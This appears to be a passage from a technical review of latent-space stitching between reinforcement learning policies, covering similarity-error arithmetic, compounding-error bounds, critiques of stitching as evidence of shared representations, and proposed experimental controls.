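| CarRacing, slow task | Seed, task, appearance | SAPS | Not reported | 774 | 996 |
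| LunarLander | Seed, background | SAPS | 0.92 to 0.99 | 8 to 52 | 192 to 221 |
| Pong | Seed, background | R3L | Not reported | −7 to 8 | 20 to 21 |
| Boxing | Seed, background | R3L | Not reported | 11 to 66 | 88 to 95 |
| Breakout | Seed, background | R3L | Not reported | 14 to 71 | 77 to 146 |
| Arm, pushing and picking | Task, locked joint | Relative | 0.993, from a reaching task | 2 to 27% | Not reported |
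| Arm with two cameras | Camera | Relative, covariance penalty | Higher than unaligned | 60 to 97% | 100% |

Similarity distinguishes aligned agents from unaligned ones, but it predicts performance much less well among aligned agents. Without alignment, matched frames had a similarity of only 0.23 to 0.30, and the agents failed in both CarRacing and LunarLander. With alignment, similarities covered the same range in both tasks, but the agents kept nearly all of their driving performance in CarRacing and landed very poorly in LunarLander.

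Ricciardi and colleagues give a single range for both games and both methods, so we can't tell from the published figures whether the LunarLander encoders matched less well than the CarRacing ones.

### How much error a similarity of 0.99 allows

For two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c, the distance between them, as a fraction of that length, is

√(2(1 − c)).

At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the error is 14 percent of the vector's length, and at 0.92 it is 40 percent. Errors of this size could easily change an agent's action, even though Ricciardi and colleagues call encodings in this range "near-identical".

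Whether a small alignment error changes an agent's action depends on the error's direction. Suppose a controller computes a steering command as w · z, where z is a latent vector of length 1 with 256 entries. An error of length 0.14 along w changes the command by 0.14‖w‖. In a random direction, the same error typically changes it by 0.14‖w‖/√256, or about 0.009‖w‖. The first error has sixteen times the effect of the second, yet both can leave the cosine similarity at 0.99, so a measure that counts all directions equally can't distinguish them.

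A high average similarity can also hide low similarity in the few frames that matter most. If the similarity is 0.99 in 99 percent of frames and zero in the remaining 1 percent, the mean is still 0.98. In LunarLander, that 1 percent could be the moments before touchdown.

### From one wrong action to a lost episode

A wrong steering command moves the car, which changes every later frame, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next. If the car drifts towards the edge of the road, the encoder receives frames unlike most of those in a skilled drive, and the next latent error may be larger.

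The encoder and the controller may each cope with such frames, because agents trained by reinforcement learning make many mistakes early in training and so have probably visited the edge of the road. The alignment is more likely to fail on them, because the anchors come from a skilled agent's driving and include few such frames.

Research on imitation learning provides a way to calculate how far such errors can spread. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner's mistakes compound because its own actions determine the states it meets. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the learner chooses a different action with probability ε. If J is the expected total cost, π the learner and π* the expert, then

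J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the chance of making any mistake during an episode, which is at most Tε. The other arises because a learner that has left the expert's states might incur the maximum penalty at every remaining step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra penalty does grow with the square of T on some problems.

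The bound applies to stitching if we treat the controller's original agent as the expert. Then ε is the share of that agent's states in which the stitched agent, given the matching observation, would choose a different command. The bound holds whatever causes the disagreement, so it covers badly aligned latent vectors as well as poor imitation. But it assumes that actions either agree or disagree. If the commands are continuous, as for a robot arm, the two agents would almost never choose exactly the same action, so ε would be near 1 and the bound would be useless.

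### When the loss grows more slowly

The bound allows for the worst case, in which the learner never recovers. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound for tasks that allow recovery. Suppose the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the episode. If the mistake never adds more than u to the total cost, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to T. However, ε must be measured in the states the learner itself visits, so a low error rate on a skilled agent's recordings isn't enough.

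In some settings, the expected loss doesn't grow quadratically with episode length, even if the learner can't recover from mistakes. Let p be the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in an episode, and let R be the difference between the best and worst possible returns. The learner's episode is the same as the expert's until the learner departs, so the expected loss is at most pR. R can be independent of episode length, as in Pong, where it is always 42.

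Nor does p have to grow with T. Suppose a learner has N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own deterministic policy, and picks one that reproduces every action in n demonstrated episodes. A candidate that departs from the expert with probability p would pass this test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, the chosen policy therefore has

p ≤ ln(20N)/n,

which doesn't contain T. Longer episodes give a policy more chances to go wrong, but each demonstration also checks more of its actions.

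This guarantee doesn't apply to SAPS or R3L. SAPS fits its map to latent vectors from individual frames, without checking the resulting actions on those frames or over whole episodes. R3L doesn't check the stitched agent's actions either.

### A numerical example

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 steps. In a forgiving task, the agent loses 5 points for each mistake and then carries on as before, while in an unforgiving task, a mistake ends the episode. The table gives the expected loss in each case and the chance of completing an episode without a mistake.

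| Steps in the episode | Points lost, recovery possible | Points lost, mistake ends the episode | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 368 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 15 | 2,051 | 5% |

The agent chooses correctly 99.9 percent of the time in every row. Over 1,000 steps, it keeps 99.5 percent of the points in one task and 63 percent in the other. If the reward came only at the end, as most of the reward for a successful landing does, the agent would get it in 37 percent of episodes.

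Poor alignment off the road can make even the forgiving task harder. Suppose the agent loses a point for every step off course and needs five correct actions in a row to return. If it almost never errs during those steps, it loses 5 points each time it leaves the road, as before. If it errs in one in five of them, the average loss rises to about 10 points, and if it errs in half of them, to 62. Measurements on a recording of a skilled agent could be identical in all three cases, because that agent rarely leaves the road.

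### CarRacing

CarRacing mostly fits this account. Ricciardi and colleagues say that mistakes matter far less in it than in the Atari games, and stitching reduced performance only slightly there when just the seed and colour changed.

Results on the slow task don't settle whether the loss grows in proportion to episode length or to its square. The task allows 3,000 steps instead of 1,000, so the loss would triple in the first case and increase ninefold in the second. With SAPS and encoders trained on the near camera, the loss was 218 points on the slow task. On the three tasks with 1,000 steps, it was 26 for ordinary driving, 40 with scrambled commands and 75 without the idle command. The slow task's loss is therefore between 2.9 and 8.4 times as large, depending on the comparison, which is compatible with either kind of growth. The slow task also has different rewards, whereas a proper test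 would change only the number of steps.

Recovery doesn't fully explain the losses. SAPS lost 154 points with far-camera encoders but only 26 with the others, although the game, controllers and episode length were the same. The extra loss must therefore come from larger or more frequent errors, as one would expect from the mismatch between the two views.

### LunarLander

Landing is an unforgiving task because a crash can't be undone. If compounding error caused the failures, some episodes should end in landings and others in crashes. The published standard deviations of 44 to 61 at first seem too small for such a split.

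The standard deviations may be small only because they describe averages over episodes rather than individual returns. Suppose an agent lands in 40 percent of episodes, with a return of 200 when it lands and −100 when it doesn't. Its mean return is 20. The standard deviation is 147 for individual returns but only 46 for averages over ten episodes. A mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 46 are close to the result for a white encoder with a white controller, which had a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 56.

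The published figures would also fit agents that land badly in every episode and score about 20 each time. That would suggest a consistent error in the latent vector rather than an occasional mistake with serious consequences. Returns from individual episodes would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper gives only averages.

Compounding errors alone are a weaker explanation for why alignment barely helped the low-gravity controllers. Ricciardi and colleagues acknowledge that a linear map may not be enough when environments differ more widely.

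### Pong and Boxing

The stitched Pong agents mostly won or lost by wide margins, and compounding error doesn't explain why. Errors can build up within a rally, but play restarts after each point, so they are unlikely to carry over to the next.

If a stitched agent had an even chance of winning each point, the winner of a game to 21 would lead by about 5 points on average. Margins would be wider if some encoder-controller pairs made a consistent error, or if the same trajectory kept repeating because the game is close to deterministic.

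In Boxing, scores depended strongly on which controller the agent used. Compounding error could explain this if some controllers recover better than others, but it could also be that some controllers are more sensitive to latent errors.

### Robot arms

In the arm experiments of Jian and colleagues, a similarity of 0.993 still allows an error of about 12 percent of the latent vector's length. That similarity was also measured on a reaching task with no moving object. Once an arm pushes a cube in the wrong direction, the cube's position and velocity may be unlike anything in the anchor set. But several of the stitched controllers had probably never learned the required movement, which would explain their failures without compounding error or a poor match.

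The two-camera experiments provide a better comparison, since *Perception Stitching* reports that all the policies had a success rate of 100 percent before stitching. The covariance penalty nearly tripled the stitched policies' success rate at stacking, so it must have affected how much performance the policies lost when stitched.

The covariance penalty could have helped by improving the match or by making the controllers less sensitive to errors. Jian and colleagues also tried penalising the size of the latent vectors, which earlier work had used to counter drift away from demonstrated states. This helped in some cases, but generally less than the covariance penalty. This suggests that drift was not the main problem, but the evidence is weak because either penalty could affect both drift and alignment.

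Errors may also accumulate through a controller's memory. The policies for moving the can and opening the door had recurrent controllers, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, so a bad latent vector can affect later actions even if the next image is normal. These two tasks had the lowest success rates with the full method, but they may also be harder tasks. Testing whether memory contributes would require training recurrent and non-recurrent controllers on the same task.

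### Separating compounding error from a poor match

The most direct measurement is how often a stitched agent chooses the same action as an intact agent in the same states. An experimenter would record the intact agent's episodes and give the stitched agent the matching observations without letting it act. Errors couldn't compound in this test, so frequent disagreement would indicate a poor match. If the two nearly always agreed but the stitched agent still scored badly when it acted for itself, compounding errors would be the likelier cause.

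Agreement needs a baseline, because two competent drivers can brake at different moments. One baseline is the agreement between the intact agent and another intact agent trained from a different seed. The experimenter should also report agreement separately for critical moments, such as the last second before landing, and measure how much each disagreement hurts performance.

Measuring return at different episode lengths would show how losses build up. The experimenter could vary the length within one task by letting an intact agent fly the spacecraft until 10, 50 or 200 steps before landing, then switching to the stitched agent. If the stitched agent failed even over the last 10 steps, a long accumulation of errors could not be the reason.

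Reversing the order would test whether the agent can still recover. In CarRacing, the stitched agent could drive for 100 steps before the controller's original agent took over with its own encoder. Ross and colleagues use this order in their proof, where the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts after that. If the original agent nearly always got back on course, the states the stitched agent reached would still be recoverable, and the stitched agent's failure to recover would have to come from its own actions in those states.

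A further test would collect anchors from the states the stitched agent itself reaches. This resembles Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks an expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and retrains the learner with those answers added to the data. For stitching, the experimenter needs only matching observations, not correct actions. In a deterministic simulator, the experimenter could get those observations by replaying the stitched agent's commands in the other visual style.

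SAPS is well suited to this test because refitting its map is quick, whereas new anchors would require retraining R3L's controllers.

The comparison should include a map refitted with the same number of extra anchors from a skilled agent, because more data could improve any fit. If the return rises only when the extra anchors come from the stitched agent's own states, poor coverage was part of the problem. If those anchors don't raise the return and the refitted map still predicts those states badly, the two latent spaces probably differ in a way that the map can't represent.

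## What a working or failing combination proves

When a controller works with another policy's encoder, the result can suggest that the two policies represent the world in the same way. In R3L, Ricciardi and colleagues write that their experiments "highlight underlying shared structures in RL". How well a result supports such a claim depends on how much the map between the two parts can change and on how much information the controller needs.

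### Ranking the possible results

The table ranks the possible results from the strongest evidence of shared structure to the weakest.

| The parts work together | What the two policies must share | Examples in control |
|---|---|---|
| With no map | The same coordinates | No clear case (naive stitching scored 175 in CarRacing, against 829 for intact agents) |
| After a rotation or reflection | The same distances between states | Possibly SAPS |
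| After an affine map | The same information in linearly related forms | SAPS |
| After a layer trained on the task | Enough information for the layer to produce the right actions | The aim of *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* |
| Only after training in a common format | Whatever the format doesn't already impose | R3L, Policy Stitching, Perception Stitching, Devin's grid |

Stitching that works without a map between the latent spaces would be the strongest evidence of shared structure if the policies started from different random weights. Two policies fine-tuned from the same pretrained encoder may be compatible simply because they kept its coordinates.

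Testing several maps on the same pair of policies is more informative than a single score. If an affine map works and a rotation doesn't, the policies encode the same information but with different distances between states. If only a trained layer works, the fitted maps may have missed directions that the controller uses. The layer may also have learned to output latent vectors that produce good actions but are quite unlike those the controller learned to use.

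### The case for stitching as evidence

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) contrasts two hypotheses about what training produces. Under the "snowflakes" hypothesis, every network learns internal representations that are incompatible with those of other networks. Under the "Anna Karenina" hypothesis, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Only the second hypothesis predicts that parts of separately trained networks should be interchangeable.

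To test this, they measured a stitching penalty. If L is the error rate, A is the network that supplies the later layers and B is the one that supplies the earlier layers, then

penalty = min over s of L(A_later ∘ s ∘ B_early) − L(A),

where s is a simple layer trained on the task. On CIFAR-10, networks trained from different seeds could be joined at any depth with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, the penalty was at most about 5 points when one network had learned from labels and the other had learned its features without them.

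Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching is more informative than comparing latent vectors directly. Adding 1,000 random numbers to every latent vector lowers a similarity score, although no information has been lost. A stitching layer can ignore the extra numbers. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. When Bansal and colleagues joined early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images to a network trained on 10,000, the second network became more accurate.

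They also replaced the trained early layers with untrained ones to check whether the stitching layer alone could explain the result. The penalty was high, especially at deeper cuts. But when they retrained all the later layers instead of just the stitching layer, the test could fail to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. The same caution applies to Policy Stitching's fine-tuned agents.

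*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared stitching layers trained on the task with maps fitted only to the latent vectors. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the trained layers preserved nearly all of the accuracy at most depths and at least 80 percent of it at every depth. Maps fitted by least squares did well at some depths and failed completely at others. A failed fit therefore doesn't prove that two networks are incompatible.

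A closer match between latent vectors does not always make a stitched network perform better. When Csiszárik and colleagues started from the least-squares map and trained it on the task, the stitched network improved even though its latent vectors moved further from the target network's. They also limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, and learning the directions through training worked better than keeping those of greatest variation. Similarly, a map between two driving agents could reproduce most of the variation in the latent vectors and still lose the car's exact distance from the edge of the road.

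### Stitching networks that use different information

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) argue that a successful stitch doesn't show that two networks capture similar information. Their main experiments use MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds. One network learned to recognise the digit while the colour varied at random, and another learned to recognise the colour while the digit varied. They joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers, then trained the stitching layer on images in which each digit always had the same colour. At all five depths they tested, the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone.

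The colour network might have passed on some of the digit's shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained an encoder on plain coloured images, which contained no digits, and joined it to a network trained only on greyscale digits. They also trained and tested the stitching layer on the plain coloured images. The combination classified these images with 100 percent accuracy at every depth.

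A further experiment replaced the encoder with ten random vectors, one for each class, and thousands of noisy variants of each. A trained stitching layer could connect these clusters to the digit network with no loss of accuracy. Another experiment stitched a network to itself so that it gave every digit the label of the next one, labelling a 7 as an 8. This also worked, especially at the later layers.

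The results on larger networks depended on the depth of the cut. The next table gives percent accuracy at three of the six depths, along with the accuracy that the network supplying the later layers had on its own task.

| Early part | Later part | Earliest cut | Third cut | Last cut | Later network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of noise | ImageNet classifier | 5 | 97 | 100 | 76 |
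| ImageNet classifier, ten categories | Birdsong classifier | 15 | 25 | 88 | 78 |
| Classifier trained on restyled images | ImageNet classifier | 11 | 18 | 49 | 76 |

In the birdsong test, stitching at the last cut amounts to training a new linear classifier on ImageNet features. Only one linear layer follows the stitching layer there, and two linear layers in a row can do no more than one. The birdsong network therefore contributes almost nothing, which makes the result less surprising than it looks. The combination did much worse when more layers followed the cut.

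Smith and colleagues think the stitches worked largely because the representations formed clear clusters. Accuracy fell when they widened the noise clusters so that the clusters overlapped more. The algebra supports this explanation, because an affine map in a space with d dimensions can send up to d + 1 cluster centres in general position to any targets. A layer trained with labels can therefore send the "red" cluster to the region that the digit network classifies as zero.

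A classifier only has to assign an image to one of a few groups. A controller that steers in proportion to the car's position also needs the order and spacing of the states within each group, which separate clusters don't provide. The critique is therefore weaker for finely graded control than for agents that choose among a few commands, such as those in CarRacing, because those agents may need only a coarse description of the road.

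### Trained layers and fitted maps

Many of these misleading results depend on training the stitching layer with labels, because the layer can learn from them where each cluster should go. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) tests whether maps fitted to the latent vectors are more reliable.

One study trained ten ResNets and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then searched each network for the best replacement for each of its layers, which should be the layer itself. With fitted maps, it always was. With trained stitching layers, it was 64 percent of the time in ResNets and 24 percent in transformers. Between ResNets with different seeds, the best replacement found with trained stitching layers was the corresponding layer 35 percent of the time. With fitted maps, the figure was 66 percent when judged by the stitched network's accuracy and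 93 percent when judged by the distance between latent vectors. Neither method did well between transformers.

Balogh and Jelasity attribute the errors to stitching layers that produce latent vectors unlike any the later network normally receives, but that happen to give the right label. Near-ties may also contribute, because if several layers can be joined with almost no loss of accuracy, small differences decide which one counts as the best.

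SAPS fits its map without using rewards, and R3L needs no fitted map, so neither can exploit the controller in this way. Their results are therefore better evidence of shared structure than an equally good score from a trained layer.

Fitted maps can still mislead. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the critique by Smith and colleagues and extend it to fitted maps. They trained one network on photographs with an added pixel pattern whose colour revealed the category, so the network could learn to classify them without using the object. They then joined it to an ordinary network and tested the combination on images with both the object and the pattern. At the deeper layers, even a fitted map gave high agreement with the ordinary network. The colour always matched the object in these images, so a map can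 translate one into the other.

The same could happen between policies. A skilled driver slows down before a bend, so speed and curvature are correlated in recordings of its driving. If one encoder represents speed and another represents curvature, a map fitted to those recordings could partly convert one into the other. The map would fail when the car reached a bend too fast, which a stitched agent is more likely to do than the skilled driver.

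Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a stricter test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's early layers represent it almost exactly as they do the photograph. They then fit the map on these artificial images, using the second network's responses to them as targets, and test it on ordinary photographs. If the second network represents the artificial image and the photograph differently, the map learns the wrong targets and the stitched network performs poorly.

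In this test, agreement between the pixel-reading network and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance level as the cut moved deeper. It fell less for two ordinary networks trained from different seeds. Networks trained to resist small deliberate changes to their input matched one another better than other pairs did.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity, and they tested only image classifiers. The test may also be too strict for policies, because two driving agents could respond differently to artificial noise and still agree on every frame the game can produce. A version for control could instead search real game frames for pairs that encoder A represents identically but that lead the controller's original agent to choose different commands. Each pair would reveal information that the controller needs and encoder A has lost.

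### When training determines a representation up to a linear map

There is also a theoretical reason to expect affine maps to work. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder et al., 2020) shows that the representations of many discriminative models, which predict an output from an input, are identifiable up to a linear transformation. With unlimited data and computation, the representations of two such models should therefore differ only by a linear map. In the paper's experiments with finite data, representations came closer to this as the models and datasets grew.

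A network that ends in a softmax layer shows how this can happen. Suppose it turns the latent vector z(x) into a probability for each output a, in proportion to

exp(wₐ · z(x) + cₐ).

Comparing output a with output 1 gives

log [p(a | x) / p(1 | x)] = (wₐ − w₁) · z(x) + cₐ − c₁.

If a second network assigns the same probabilities to every input, its latent vector z′(x) must satisfy

(wₐ − w₁) · z(x) + cₐ − c₁ = (w′ₐ − w′₁) · z′(x) + c′ₐ − c′₁

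for every a. When z has d dimensions and the vectors wₐ − w₁ span all of them, these equations determine z as an affine function of z′. That requires at least d + 1 outputs.

A CarRacing agent has five outputs, one for each command, so two agents producing the same probabilities would determine at most four directions of the vector that enters the last layer. Ricciardi and colleagues also cut the network earlier, with nonlinear layers between the cut and the output. The argument doesn't apply to that earlier cut, because different encoders with different later layers can compute the same probabilities.

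Two good agents don't need to have the same probabilities either. Reinforcement learning rewards choosing the right command, and an agent can do this with very different latent vectors. If the logits of two commands differ by 10, the agent chooses the better one with a probability of 99.995 percent. If they differ by 20, the probability is above 99.9999 percent. The behaviour is practically the same, but the latent vector may have moved twice as far in the direction that separates the two commands.

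The theory therefore doesn't predict that SAPS will work at the layer where Ricciardi and colleagues cut their agents. The agents' high driving scores are evidence of a regularity the theory doesn't explain.

A later analysis, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), bounds the error after stitching by a measure of how closely two encoders' similarity scores for pairs of inputs match. This supports expecting a stitch to work when the representations are similar. It doesn't support inferring similar representations from a successful stitch, and experiments by Smith and colleagues show why that inference can fail.

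### What relative training and paired anchors contribute

Training on relative representations gives agents part of the compatibility that stitching measures, because the format removes differences in rotation and scale. But it doesn't determine the angles between states and anchors, and each R3L agent trains alone, with no reward for agreeing with another agent. So when an R3L encoder works with another seed's controller, the two agents must have placed states at similar angles to the anchors. This is evidence about agents trained in that format, and ordinary agents might arrange their states differently. SAPS provides more direct evidence about ordinary agents because it fits a map between their latent spaces after training.

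Paired anchors also tell us which states correspond. Maiorca argues that this correspondence reveals geometric structure that the networks already share. But a map can match the anchors even if no such structure exists, so the evidence has to come from pairs that weren't used to fit the map.

The number of anchors determines how misleading the fit can be. If two sets of random vectors are unrelated, an affine map fitted to n anchors in d dimensions explains on average

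d / (n − 1)

of the variation in the target vectors, provided that n is greater than d. Even with 2d + 1 anchors, the map still explains half the variation.

Even a rotation can appear to align two unrelated latent spaces. With as many anchors as dimensions, the best rotation between two unrelated sets of high-dimensional random vectors gives an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 on the anchors. With ten times as many anchors, the average drops to roughly 0.25. These figures are only a guide, because real latent vectors vary mostly in a few directions.

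The driving scores are less vulnerable to this problem, because an agent using a map that had merely memorised the anchors would steer badly on the tracks Ricciardi and colleagues used for testing. A good return is therefore evidence that the map works beyond the anchors, but only for the features that affect the agent's driving.

A map can do well on held-out pairs just by matching clusters. Suppose both encoders separate straights, left bends and right bends into three groups. A map that sends each group to its counterpart will do well on new frames from the same groups, even if it loses differences in the car's position within a group. An experimenter should therefore also measure how well the map predicts those differences, such as between two left-bend frames with the car at different distances from the edge.

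### What a controller can detect

Stitching tests only the features that the controller uses. If two encoders represent the car's position and the next bend in the same way but differ on everything else, the stitched agent may still drive perfectly. Bansal and colleagues see this as an advantage, because features that don't affect performance shouldn't count against a network. But it also means that a high return supports only the claim that the encoders share what this controller needs, not that they represent the whole scene in the same way.

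Joining one encoder to controllers for several tasks tests more of what the encoder represents, if the tasks need different information. The fairly high SAPS scores on the slow task are therefore evidence that the encoder represents the car's speed as well as the shape of the road.

A controller that tolerates errors also makes a weaker test than a sensitive one. If a driver can still score 800 with a lot of noise added to its latent vectors, a stitched score of 800 doesn't require a close match. Measuring the scores of intact agents at several noise levels would show how close a match a given score implies.

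### Finding the cause of a failed combination

A failure has even more possible explanations. Smith and colleagues point out that a stitch may fail because the representations aren't linearly related or only because the experimenter didn't find a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues likewise treat the score of a trained stitch as a lower bound, since training can get stuck at a poor solution. When the stitched networks are policies, failure can have other causes too, and each needs its own test.

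| Possible cause | Test | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak source policy | Run both intact policies on their own tasks | One of them already scores badly |
| Skill missing from the controller | Give the controller its own encoder on the new task | It still fails |
| Information missing from the encoder | Freeze the encoder and train a new controller on it | The new controller fails too |
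| Too few or badly chosen anchors | Refit with more pairs from a wider range of states | The match improves on held-out pairs |
| Nonlinear relation | Fit an affine and a nonlinear map to the same large set of pairs | Only the nonlinear map predicts held-out pairs well |
| Compounding error | Compare actions on recorded episodes | The actions agree, but the agent fails when it acts for itself |

Tests of the source policies should come first, because a better map can't add a skill that a policy never learned. Some Policy Stitching controllers, for example, had probably never learned to grasp.

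Training a new controller on the frozen encoder, as in the ball-and-bucket experiment, can show whether a combination failed because the encoder's output lacks necessary information or because its coordinates don't match the original controller's. If the new controller succeeds, the next step is to try different anchors and then a nonlinear map.

A nonlinear map requires a separate check because a flexible network can learn to compute new features from the encoder's output. Its success may show only that the encoder preserved most of the image.

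### Controls for policy experiments

The policy studies include some of the controls needed to interpret a successful stitch, but they appear to lack the ones that would best separate shared structure from other explanations.

| Control | What it would rule out | Policy studies |
|---|---|---|
| Naive stitching | That the parts fit without alignment | R3L, SAPS, Policy Stitching and Perception Stitching |
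| Change of seed alone | That a change of camera, task or robot caused the loss | R3L and SAPS; Policy Stitching for latent distances only |
| Untrained encoder | That any encoder would work with the same map | Apparently none |
| Shuffled anchors | That the match doesn't depend on the pairing | Apparently none |
| Held-out states | That the map only memorised its anchors | New tracks or trials for behaviour; apparently no reported fit on held-out pairs |
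| Change to a single feature | That the map relies on features that merely occur together | Apparently none |

The most important test missing from SAPS may be one with an untrained convolutional encoder. Even with random weights, such an encoder passes on much of the image, including roughly where the edges of the road are. Since CarRacing's graphics are simple, an affine map might recover most of what a trained controller needs from it. If the resulting agent scored about 800, the SAPS scores would show that an affine map can extract the road's shape from almost any encoder, but little about what training makes encoders share. If it scored about as badly as naive stitching, training must have contributed something that the map needs.

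In this control, the trained and untrained encoders should use the same number of dimensions and the same number of anchors. For relative representations, the experimenter would compute similarities from the untrained encoder and pass them to an R3L controller.

If the anchors are shuffled, so that each frame from one agent is paired with a random frame from the other, the map can learn little beyond the average latent vector. The similarity it achieves on held-out frames is then a baseline for the reported values of 0.92 to 0.99. If shuffled pairs also gave 0.9, most of the apparent match would come from what all the frames have in common.

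A second shuffle would test the clustering explanation, much as Smith and colleagues did when they shifted the digit labels. The experimenter would pair straights with left bends, left bends with right bends, and right bends with straights, choosing frames at random within each group. The resulting agent should drive badly because the pairs are wrong. But suppose the map fitted to these pairs predicted new pairs of the same kind almost as well as the correct map predicts correct pairs. The measured match would then show only that both encoders separate the three kinds of road.

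Changing one feature at a time would give the most specific evidence. In a simulator, an experimenter can move the car slightly to the left while keeping the track and speed fixed, then pass the original and shifted states through encoder A and the map. The change in the mapped vector should resemble the change in encoder B's vector for the same two states, and the controller should correct its steering by about the same amount whether it receives the mapped vectors or encoder B's own. Repeating this for speed, heading and curvature would show which features the two policies represent in the same way.

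The same method can test speed and curvature separately, even if they always occur together when a skilled agent drives. The experimenter would place the car at the same bend at several speeds, including speeds a skilled agent would avoid. With a robot arm, the experimenter would move the cube while keeping the hand still. The heatmaps in Perception Stitching mark image regions that influence the action, but they don't show whether moving an object changes the latent vector in the way the controller was trained on.
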